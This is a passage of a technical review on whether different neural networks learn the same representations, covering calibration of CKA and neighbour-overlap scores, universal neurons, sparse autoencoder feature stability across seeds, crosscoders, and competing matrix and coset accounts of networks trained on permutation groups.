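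| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. Calibration mainly weakened the tendency for CKA to rise with capability, though ordinary linear CKA still had a correlation of 0.45 with capability. The trend in neighbour overlap hardly changed.

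A version of CKA that counts only inputs very close together gave no significant agreement for most pairs. So the models matched on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how close those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They say it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one. Two networks that arrange all their inputs in the same way must have the same neighbours, but the six-input example shows that the reverse doesn't hold. The refinement also fits the main evidence of Huh and colleagues, which was neighbour overlap.

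### The dispute over what converges

The Aristotelian reading soon met objections. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) points out that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA covers the whole dataset, while neighbour overlap is local, and CKA depends on exact distances, which neighbour overlap ignores. Either could account for a difference between their results.

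To separate these, they built a score that covers the whole dataset but ignores distances. For each network, they connected all 1,024 inputs into a minimum spanning tree, which has 1,023 links chosen to make their total length as small as possible. The score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. After calibration, the score still tended to rise with model capability, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

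You and colleagues then gave less credit to shared neighbours and links when the two networks disagreed about the distance. Under a lenient setting, where a twofold difference in distance halves the credit, the neighbour score kept about 86% of its original value and the tree score about 83%. Under a much stricter setting, where a 1% difference removes nearly two-thirds of the credit, both fell below 6%. They acknowledge that a stricter rule inevitably lowers the scores somewhat, but the rise with capability also flattened, which is more informative. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart the inputs are.

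Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied a month later, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, that the tree score is less global than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, these links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared. The tree score is therefore mostly neighbour overlap with k = 1, which makes the 0.968 correlation unsurprising. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but with no clear trend by model size.

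Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration removed the CKA trend. The chance level of CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions along which its activations vary substantially. When researchers shuffle the inputs and take the best score across all layer pairs, the threshold closely follows the layers with the highest effective dimension, even if the models match best at other layers. If the threshold grows faster than the raw score as models get larger, the trend can vanish or reverse. In the LLaMA-1 family, the rank correlation between CKA and model size fell from 0.68 before calibration to −0.85 after it. In the Pythia family, where the raw score grew faster, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89.

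When they instead compared layers at a fixed depth, halfway through the model or at the end, the calibrated CKA trend kept its direction in all four model families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Two of the families had only three model sizes each, so their trends are not statistically reliable. The two papers also disagree about bias-corrected CKA. Calibration removed its trend in the 204 pairs but hardly changed it in the four families. One paper measured the trend across all pairs together and the other within families, which may explain the difference.

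The shuffle test is still a valid way to check whether two models are more similar than chance, but using the rescaled scores to rank pairs of different sizes is harder to justify.

Neighbour overlap can be sensitive to extreme activation values. Huh and colleagues cut off the largest values before measuring distances, because transformers often have a few extreme ones. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for layers halfway through the BLOOMZ models, the correlation between neighbour overlap and model size went from 0.84 to −0.92. The correlation between CKA and model size also went from positive to negative.

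The number of test inputs also affects the score. With k fixed at 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. According to Shi and colleagues, an earlier 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, took a similar drop as a sign that models share only coarse structure. They argue that at least part of the drop comes from scale, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set are closer and harder to agree on. When k grew in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed almost constant. With k fixed, the overlap expected by chance also fell, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from just over twice chance to about 14 times chance. For Pythia models that differed only in their seed, the overlap barely changed as the test set grew, which suggests that they agree on much finer distinctions than a vision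 model and a language model do.

A similarity score therefore depends partly on the test inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also makes this point, and adds that there is no consensus on what the models are supposed to be converging to.

### Agreement before and after the decision

None of these comparisons takes account of what a model does with its activations, which Usama and Chang (2026) tried to include in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They gave 16 language models 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and compared all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The difference was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the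 91 pairs.

They conclude that language models process their inputs in similar ways but reason differently. If so, findings about how a model processes input should transfer to other models better than findings about reasoning in its later layers.

The scores behind this conclusion are not calibrated. Usama and Chang used ordinary linear CKA on mean-centred activations, with permutation tests for the key comparisons, and they list the ratio of inputs to neurons as a limitation. By the formula above, unrelated layers of 2,048 neurons with evenly spread activity would score about 0.72 on 800 questions. Width alone can't explain the drop from 0.875 to 0.274, because a model's layers usually have the same width. But effective dimension can vary between layers, and the chance level varies with it. Subtracting a shuffled baseline separately for the early and late layers would show how much of the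 drop is real.

The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a different analysis and doesn't explain how this fits with 0.274. Even a real drop wouldn't establish that the models reason differently. Rotating a representation doesn't change its CKA score, but stretching it can, so the networks of Gupta and colleagues, which give identical outputs from different internals, could also get a low score.

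The comparison with untrained models may be the most useful result for judging other papers. Pairs of randomly initialised models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for pairs of trained models, and their neighbour overlap was also higher. A raw CKA of 0.8 between two language models is therefore not evidence that they have learned the same things.

The models were also more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830), except in mathematics, where the pattern reversed. If the models were converging on an accurate picture of the world, we would expect them to be more alike on the questions they got right. These scores are uncalibrated too, and each is based on only about 200 questions, which makes chance similarity a bigger concern.

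Usama and Chang then looked for a shared feature that the models don't use. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answer would be right, and tested the probe on another model. It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 55% for a probe trained on shuffled labels and 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions the probe relied on, 1.5% of answers changed, but this test used only the five questions that all 14 models had solved. On a larger set of questions that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% changed.

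This fits the earlier point that information can be present in a network without driving its output, but the evidence for a shared feature is thin. The probe beat simple guessing by about three percentage points. The paper doesn't explain how a probe trained on one model can run on another with a different number of neurons, or report the effect of removing random directions instead. It is also unclear why a model would need this information to choose its answer. The probe may be detecting how difficult a question is, and deleting that information wouldn't necessarily change the answer, even if the model uses it for something else.

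### What a score can show about a single feature

A high CKA between two networks is very weak evidence that a feature found in one, such as a feature for commas, also exists in the other. If a layer's activations vary equally along 768 directions and only one carries the comma signal, deleting that direction removes the feature completely. But with enough inputs to make chance similarity negligible, the CKA between the original layer and the edited copy is still √(767/768), or about 0.9993 out of a maximum of 1.

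A low score doesn't rule out a shared feature either. Two networks could both detect commas and use that information in the same way while differing in almost everything else. If the direction that represents commas accounts for little of the total variation, it will hardly affect CKA and may rarely change which inputs are nearest neighbours.

The score also can't settle whether "comma" is the right label. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures based on covariance can't resolve what philosophers call the disjunction problem, which is that a state triggered by two things might represent just one of them or either. Two networks' similarity scores for pairs of sentences can match perfectly whether the feature they share represents commas or breaks between clauses. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis may require analysing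 how models use their representations in tasks.

A high calibrated CKA helps with planning a transfer experiment. It suggests that the main directions in the two networks have a similar layout, so a rotation fitted between them has a reasonable chance of carrying a prominent feature across. To test whether the second network has the comma feature, the researcher has to look for a matching neuron or dictionary feature there, then change its activation and check whether the output responds as it did in the first network.

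## Matching neurons and dictionary features between models

To find out whether a second network also has a comma feature, researchers need a rule for when two features count as the same. They can run both networks on the same text and pair the features whose activations rise and fall together, which works for any two models. They can also compare the features' directions, but only if both directions are in the same coordinate system, as they are when two SAEs are trained on one model.

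### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee and colleagues correlated the activations of every neuron in one of their five GPT2-medium networks with those of every neuron in the other four. Each network has 98,304 neurons, so each pair of networks gives almost ten billion correlations. For each neuron, they kept the best match in each of the other networks.

The best of 98,304 correlations can be fairly high even for a neuron with no real counterpart, so they subtracted a null baseline. They replaced the neurons in each layer of the other network with random mixtures of those neurons, which amounts to an approximate random rotation of the layer, and looked for the best match again. A neuron's excess correlation is

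excess = average over the other networks of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

A neuron with a best match of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 in every network has an excess of 0.6. "Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" calls a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, though it acknowledges that no threshold is principled. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in GPT2-small, which surprised the researchers.

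The other 98.7% of neurons may still represent features that the other network also has. Random mixtures of neurons contain the same information as the neurons themselves, only spread out differently, so a high excess means that the other network has a single neuron that plays roughly the same role. If the other network spreads the feature over twenty neurons, or if most of the layer follows the same pattern, the excess will be low even though the feature is there.

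A neuron with a close match in one network usually had one in the others. Among universal neurons, the best and worst of the four matches differed by only 0.105 on average. The first match nearly predicts the other three, so four matches are much weaker evidence than four independent successes would be.

One of the universal neurons activates on medical text, such as PubMed abstracts. These abstracts are also formal, so the neuron could in principle be the formal-prose feature from the earlier example. Finding its counterparts in other networks doesn't show which label is correct. Better evidence for the medical label is that the neuron doesn't activate on the non-medical kinds of text that Gurnee and colleagues examined.

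A typical neuron's input roughly follows a bell curve, while a universal neuron's input is usually well below zero and occasionally very high, as one would expect if the neuron responds to one specific, uncommon thing. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights. Training penalised large weights, so these neurons are probably useful to the network.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tested more directly whether the model uses universal neurons. They examined five GPT2-small networks at three points in training, using 5 million tokens of text. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 training steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depended much more on the threshold than on the amount of training. At 300,000 steps, 11.33% of neurons passed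 a threshold of 0.4 and only 2.41% passed 0.6.

They then set the outputs of the universal neurons to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially. Zeroing the non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little. The paper describes this second test as removing all the non-universal neurons, but that would be about 94% of the neurons in the model, and it's hard to believe that a language model could lose so many and predict almost as well as before. They may have zeroed fewer, but the paper doesn't give the number.

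Even with a smaller control group, the comparison isn't quite fair, because large weights would give universal neurons more influence whether or not they recur in other models. A better specificity control would zero the same number of non-universal neurons in the same layer, with similar weights and activation frequency. Without it, we know that universal neurons matter to the model, but not whether they matter more than non-universal neurons with equally large weights.

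Neurons have one big advantage for comparing models because they are already part of the model. Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features are. If neurons are good enough for a given purpose, researchers can compare two models without worrying about what training an SAE has added.

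### Whether a sparse autoencoder agrees with itself

Dictionary features depend on the SAE's training run as well as the model's, because the SAE has its own starting weights. If two SAEs trained on the same model find different features, a difference between SAEs trained on two models may come from SAE training rather than from the models.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of one MLP layer in Pythia-160M. All the SAEs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder, which holds the directions used to detect features, and the decoder, which holds the directions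 used to reconstruct the layer's output. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Chance matches are not a concern at that threshold, because in 768 dimensions the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others has a cosine of only about 0.15.

By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Adding more seeds to the Pythia experiment reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

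Features with no counterpart were often easy to interpret. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would activate. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and activated on fragments of words. Someone who trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for these citations. A missing dictionary feature is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the feature. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

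Agreement depends heavily on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features on each input, agreed less than an older design that penalises the total strength of the active features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used a dictionary of just 15 features on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and on average 93.3% of them matched across seeds. Fifteen features can capture only broad distinctions, and there are probably fewer good ways to choose them.

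Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, investigated which features fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were close to that average. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

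| Model | Dictionary size | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (Paulo and Belrose) | 32,768 | Same partner in encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% shared |
| Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | about 131,000 | Same rule | 30% shared |
| GPT2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 16,384 | Any decoder direction with cosine at least 0.7 | 75% average chance of reappearing |
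| 7B reasoning model (*Base Models Know How to Reason*) | 15 | One-to-one partner with cosine above 0.7 | 93.3% matched |

Gerasimov and colleagues deleted some features from the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, put the result back into GPT2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Stable features are active more often, so the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Deleting the stable features still made the predictions much worse than deleting the unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details. Automatically written descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the stable ones. Even after 10 billion tokens of training, about 8% of features were still unstable.

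Recurrence across SAE seeds is therefore some evidence that the model uses a feature, at least on average. Failure to recur is weaker evidence that a feature is meaningless, because two SAEs can, for geometric reasons, find the same thing and still disagree on every feature.

### The same space, divided along different axes

Suppose that some of a model's activations vary within a three-dimensional space, and that no particular axes in it are special. One SAE might learn the directions

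(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another might learn

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

Both sets consist of three perpendicular directions of length 1. Either set can reproduce any point in the space exactly if feature strengths can be negative, though most SAEs allow only positive ones. But the highest cosine between a direction in the first set and one in the second is 2/3 (about 0.67), so with a matching threshold of 0.7, the two SAEs have no features in common.

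Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on artificial data. They created 100 known features in 32 dimensions, confined 20 of them to a single plane, and trained SAEs on sums of eight features at a time. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly with every seed, but the features they learned in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the same thing in GPT2. A classifier trained to pick out the unstable features of one SAE from their directions alone worked almost as well on another SAE, so unstable features tend to lie in the same region each time. That region is large, though. The unstable features' effective dimension was around 60% of the full space, compared with 80% for the stable ones, whereas the artificial plane took up 2 dimensions out of 32. They acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable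 feature arises in this way.

If this explanation is right for a given group of features, researchers should compare the whole space the features span. Two models could both represent something like the tone of a passage in a few dimensions, while one model's SAE divides that space into "formal", "hostile" and "playful" and the other's divides it into three different categories. The individual features wouldn't match, but the same information about tone could still be present in both models.

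### Agreement that comes from a shared start

SAEs can also match because they were initialized the same way. In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, which restrict every decoder direction to a weighted average of fixed reference points taken from the activations, with a small allowance for deviation. Their dictionaries matched more closely across runs than those of ordinary SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that the procedure for choosing the reference points selects the same ones every time, so all the runs started from an identical decoder and the dictionaries matched perfectly before training began.

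Brzozowski and Chung trained the missing combinations on Pythia-160m and a vision model to separate the effect of the restriction from that of the shared start. The table gives the average cosine distance between paired features after training, where 0 means the two dictionaries are identical.

| SAE | Pythia-160m | Vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, different random starts | 0.200 | 0.433 |
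| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 0.243 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.112 | 0.068 |

Ordinary SAEs with the same initialization agreed best, so the restriction wasn't needed. Archetypal SAEs with different random initializations moved towards each other at about half the rate of ordinary ones.

Brzozowski and Chung recommend tracking the distance between dictionaries throughout training. If the distance starts high and falls, the data must be making the dictionaries more similar, but if it stays at zero from the start, the final agreement isn't evidence of anything. They also warn that an average activation far from zero can inflate cosines. In Pythia-160m, subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine between reference points from 0.362 to 0.002.

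Researchers also need to train the SAEs for long enough. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that SAEs learn to reconstruct activations long before their decoders agree across seeds. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving within 20 epochs (passes through the data), but agreement between decoders kept rising for more than 1,000. A common technique for reviving inactive features raised the average best cosine to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the cosine then fell below its usual level, so stopping at epoch 10 would have given a misleadingly high measure of agreement.

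Better training methods can raise agreement between independent runs. The method in *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) ties each feature's encoder direction to its decoder direction, and agreement improves early in training. Higher agreement makes dictionaries more useful as a common reference. But a method could lead every run to the same axes in a space with no special ones, and those axes would still be arbitrary.

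### Dictionary features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. They had a language model write a description of each feature from text that activated it, then tested whether the same model could use the description to identify which highlighted tokens activated the feature.

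The scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped for the largest model but were further apart for small models. In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The features in the randomised networks therefore seem to depend on each token having a consistent vector, which it has even without training.

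In the randomised networks, features at every depth mostly responded to one token or a handful of tokens, whereas features in the later layers of the trained networks were less tied to particular tokens. The feature descriptions scored well in both cases because a description such as "activates on the word Paris" is easy to check.

Matching features by their activations has a problem here. Two features that activate on "Paris" will correlate almost perfectly on the same text, whether or not either model has learned anything about the city. Most of the matches in a long list might be of this kind. Researchers could estimate how many are by using the control with two randomised networks described earlier. They could also set aside any feature whose activation can be predicted from the current token alone.

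Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a randomised GPT2. The share of stable features, meaning those that recur across SAE seeds, fell sharply, although descriptions of the features could still score well. Checking for recurrence thus caught a problem that the description scores missed. But all of these SAEs were trained on one random network, so the result doesn't show how often features from two random networks would appear to match.

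### Comparing dictionaries from different models

The cosine between two models' feature directions is undefined if their layers have different widths. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, instead pair SAE features whose activations correlate on the same text. They then compare how the paired features' directions are arranged within each model's space. Nandan and colleagues summarise the result as significant alignment between models.

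Pairing features by their activations doesn't force their directions into similar arrangements, so finding similar arrangements in the second step is further evidence that the pairs are meaningful. But the arrangements can match well across the whole dictionary even if the pair a researcher cares about is wrong.

The variation between SAE seeds also limits how well two models can appear to match. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 38% of the features in one model's dictionary have a match in another model's. If only 42% have a match, by the same rule, in a second SAE trained on the first model, then the two models agree nearly as well as the method allows. Wang and colleagues trained a second set of SAEs on their transformer for this reason.

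### Running one model's SAE on another

A stricter test is to train an SAE on one model and run it on another of the same width. Jordan McCann, in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did this with nine copies of Pythia-70m with different seeds. The score was explained variance, which is 1 if the SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing their average.

Direct transfer failed. The average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and it was negative from the third layer onwards. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that brought the second model's activations closest to the first's. When the SAE received the rotated activations, it scored between 0.85 and 0.99. (Other researchers have carried SAEs between models of different sizes with an affine map, which is less constrained than a rotation.)

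An SAE can fail in the same way on an earlier version of its own model. McCann compared an early training checkpoint with the final one at one layer of one Pythia-70m network. Direct transfer scored −0.86, and a rotation raised this to 0.73, compared with 0.907 for an SAE used on its own checkpoint. This is a single comparison, and McCann considers it the most doubtful part of the work, but it fits the argument that failed direct transfer is very weak evidence against a feature.

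A comparison with random noise suggests that a high score after rotation mostly reflects how much the activations vary along each direction, not whether the two models share individual features. McCann also studied a tiny transformer that checks whether brackets match, where the SAE's reconstructions of rotated activations scored between 0.976 and 0.990. Its reconstructions of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, although the noise has no features beyond those averages and correlations. McCann presents the noise score as a sign of how badly direct transfer fails.

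A better test is whether each feature activates on the same tokens in both models. Before rotation, the average correlation in Pythia-70m was at most 0.075 at any layer. After rotation, it was between 0.25 and 0.44, and between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. A rotation therefore transfers many features reasonably well, but far from all. In a blog post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal - but only up to an unknown random rotation*, McCann notes that the claim is untested on models with 10 billion parameters or more.

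### Directions that match when they shouldn't

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each Pythia-70m model and compared the SAEs' decoder directions without rotating anything. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best similarity was between 0.91 and 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoders align across models while the encoders read from a rotated frame.

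It's hard to see how both could be true, because a decoder writes back into the same space that its encoder reads from. Rotating the activations by R moves a feature from v to Rv, so the second SAE's decoder should point along Rv too.

McCann's own measurements imply how similar v and Rv should be. The rotation R is a d × d matrix, and its distance from the identity matrix I (which leaves everything where it is) satisfies

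‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2·tr(R)

where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. Dividing tr(R) by d gives the average cosine between a direction and its rotated copy. With d = 512 and the reported average distance of 31.99, this cosine is about 0.0006. Each feature can choose its best match from a dictionary of 4,096, which raises the expected cosine, but only to about 0.16. Features that the models share, and that differ by a random rotation, can't produce an average above 0.9.

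If every SAE started from the same random decoder and training moved the directions only slightly, the decoders would match after training regardless of what the models had learned. The paper doesn't say whether the SAEs started from the same weights.

The training data makes this more plausible. The SAEs were trained on activations from 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or about 65,000 tokens, possibly over many passes. Brzozowski and Chung used 50 million tokens when they tracked agreement during training. Their ordinary SAEs, trained from different starting weights on one layer of a single model, ended with an average best cosine of about 0.83. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differ, but we wouldn't expect SAEs on different models to agree better than independent SAEs on the same one.

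Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. They think this probably affected an earlier study that matched features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2.

An easy test of this explanation is to retrain McCann's SAEs from different starting weights and compare the decoders again. If shared starting weights were responsible, the average best cosine similarity should fall from above 0.9 to near 0.16.

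If models differ by random rotations, the features they share should have low decoder cosines until someone rotates them. That would contradict McCann's claim that a high decoder cosine is necessary for two models to share features. The finding that a rotation restores the SAE's performance would still hold, because it doesn't depend on comparing decoders. McCann lists the work of Lan and colleagues among the studies that rely on decoder cosines, but they pair features by activation, which a rotation doesn't affect.

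### Features that only one model has

Some features have no counterpart because the other model never learned them. One tool for finding these is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. If a and b are the two models' activations on the same text, a crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths z from both and uses it to reconstruct each of them:

z = σ(E_A·a + E_B·b + c)

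a′ = D_A·z, b′ = D_B·z

Here σ sets most of the strengths to zero, c is a learned offset, and E and D hold the encoder and decoder directions for each model. Every feature has one strength and two decoder directions, one for each model. If its direction in D_A is long and its direction in D_B is close to zero, the crosscoder uses that feature to reconstruct only model A.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to favour shared features because only a few features can be active at a time, and a feature that helps to reconstruct both models is usually more useful than one that helps with only one. In 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken modified the design by reserving part of the dictionary exclusively for each model, and compared models with different architectures. One feature they isolated in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B is involved in refusing requests for copyrighted material.

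A feature like this could be real and still fail every test of recurrence, because developers decide what their models should refuse. The feature would have no obvious use in a model that was never trained to refuse such requests, so its absence there would be almost no evidence against the description.

The evidence has to come from the model that has the feature. If the label is right, strengthening the feature should make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble copyright violations, and removing it should make real refusals less common. Changing a random direction by the same amount should do neither.

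A feature reserved for one model has no decoder direction in the other because the design doesn't allow one, so its place in the dictionary can't establish that the other model lacks a similar feature. Researchers could test this separately by training a probe on the other model's activations to predict when the feature is active. If the probe fails, that supports the claim that the feature belongs to one model, but if it succeeds, both models contain the information and may differ only in how they use it.

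## Small networks whose algorithm can be worked out in full

Nobody has a complete description of how a large language model works, so when two models seem to share a feature, researchers can't check their account of it against one. They can get much closer to a complete description of a small network trained on a single mathematical task, because the mathematics is known, the network may have only one hidden layer, and they can run it on every possible input. If two teams disagree about the mechanism, they can train the same networks and test both descriptions on them.

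Two teams trained networks with the same architecture to combine permutations. Both found regular patterns in nearly every network they trained, but they described the algorithm in incompatible ways.

### Permutations and cosets

A permutation is a rule for rearranging a fixed number of items. Three books on a shelf have six permutations, written here as the order each one produces from 123:

123, 132, 213, 231, 312, 321

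Doing one permutation and then another always gives a permutation. Reversing the books gives 321, and then swapping the first two gives 231. Doing the swap first and then the reversal gives 312, so order matters. Mathematicians call a collection like this a group, which roughly means that combining any two members gives a member and that every member can be undone. The permutations of five items form the group S5, which has 120 members, and those of six items form S6, which has 720.

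The permutations 123 and 213 both leave book 3 in place. They form a subgroup, because combining them never gives anything else. The cosets of a subgroup are equal-sized sets that divide up the whole group. Sorting the six permutations by where book 3 ends up gives three cosets:

{123, 213}, {132, 231}, {312, 321}

Sorting by which book ends up last gives a different division: {123, 213}, {132, 312} and {231, 321}. One division consists of left cosets and the other of right cosets.

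Cosets make it possible to solve the problem one part at a time. If the first permutation moves a book from place 1 to place 2, and the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 3, then together they move that book to place 3, wherever the other books go.

### An algorithm based on matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to take two members of a group, a and b, and output their combination, ab. The main network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The network gives every candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and picks the answer with the highest score.

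Their proposed algorithm uses representations in the mathematical sense. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying the matrices of two members gives the matrix of their combination. For permutations of three books, the matrices can be 3 × 3 grids with a single 1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere. The sum of the diagonal entries, called the trace, counts the books that stay in place. It is 3 for the permutation that moves nothing, and 1 or 0 for the others.

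The algorithm has three steps:

1. Turn the inputs into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, multiply by ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and use the trace of the result as the score.

If c is correct, undoing it cancels ab exactly. That leaves the matrix that moves nothing, which has the highest possible trace.

A group has a limited number of irreducible representations, which can't be split into smaller ones. For S5 they include the sign representation, a single number that is 1 or −1, and the standard representation, made of 4 × 4 matrices. In the main S5 network, the scores correlated at 0.767 with the traces of the standard representation, at 0.509 with the sign representation, and not at all with the others. Together they explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. The matrices that encode the inputs used only 17 of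 120 possible independent directions, 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign.

The evidence for the multiplication step was less direct. Terms corresponding to ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance of the neurons associated with the standard representation, and most of the rest reflected a or b alone. But removing the standard ρ(ab) terms raised the loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. So the network needed these terms, though the experiment doesn't show that it computed them by multiplying matrices.

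Chughtai and colleagues then checked seven groups: two cyclic groups (addition on a circle), two groups of rotations and reflections of polygons, S5, S6, and the even permutations of five items. They trained a simple network and a transformer on each group, with four seeds for each, and concluded that all 56 networks used their algorithm.

However, the representations varied. Of 50 further S5 networks that differed only in their random seed, most learned two representations, usually sign and standard, but some learned more. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the simpler networks. Chughtai and colleagues called this "mixed evidence" for universality, supporting a weak version, where networks share a family of possible circuits, but not a strong version, where they learn the same ones.

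They also couldn't explain why networks learned S5's second representation made of 4 × 4 matrices less often than the standard one, even though the second gives better performance for the same total size of weights.

### The same networks described with cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for S5 and S6 but argued that the networks work out which cosets the answer belongs to instead of multiplying matrices.

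The simplest example is a neuron whose inputs depend on whether each of two permutations is even or odd. A permutation is even if an even number of swaps can produce it and odd otherwise. Combining two even or two odd permutations gives an even one, and combining one of each gives an odd one. The neuron receives 1 from the left input if that permutation is even and −1 if it is odd. It receives −1 from the right input if that permutation is even and 1 if it is odd.

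| Left input | Right input | Sum | After ReLU | Combined permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |

(The paper's written list of cases reverses the last two rows, but its diagram has them right.) The answer must be odd when the neuron activates, but it could be odd or even when the neuron doesn't, because the ReLU turns −2 into 0. A second neuron with all the signs flipped activates in the odd case that the first one misses, so the two together separate odd answers from even ones. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two neurons for this.

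The sign only halves the number of candidates. Other neurons test more specific statements, such as whether the combined permutation moves the item in place 1 to place 5. Suppose the first permutation moves it to place j, and the second moves whatever is in place k to place 5. The statement is true exactly when j = k. In the paper's example, the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on j, and −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on k, so the sum is zero only if j = k.

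Of the 25 combinations of j and k, five give zero, ten give a positive number and ten give a negative one. When the neuron activates, the item is not in place 5. A partner neuron with the signs flipped activates in the ten negative cases. There are 25 statements of this kind for five items, and knowing which are true identifies the permutation.

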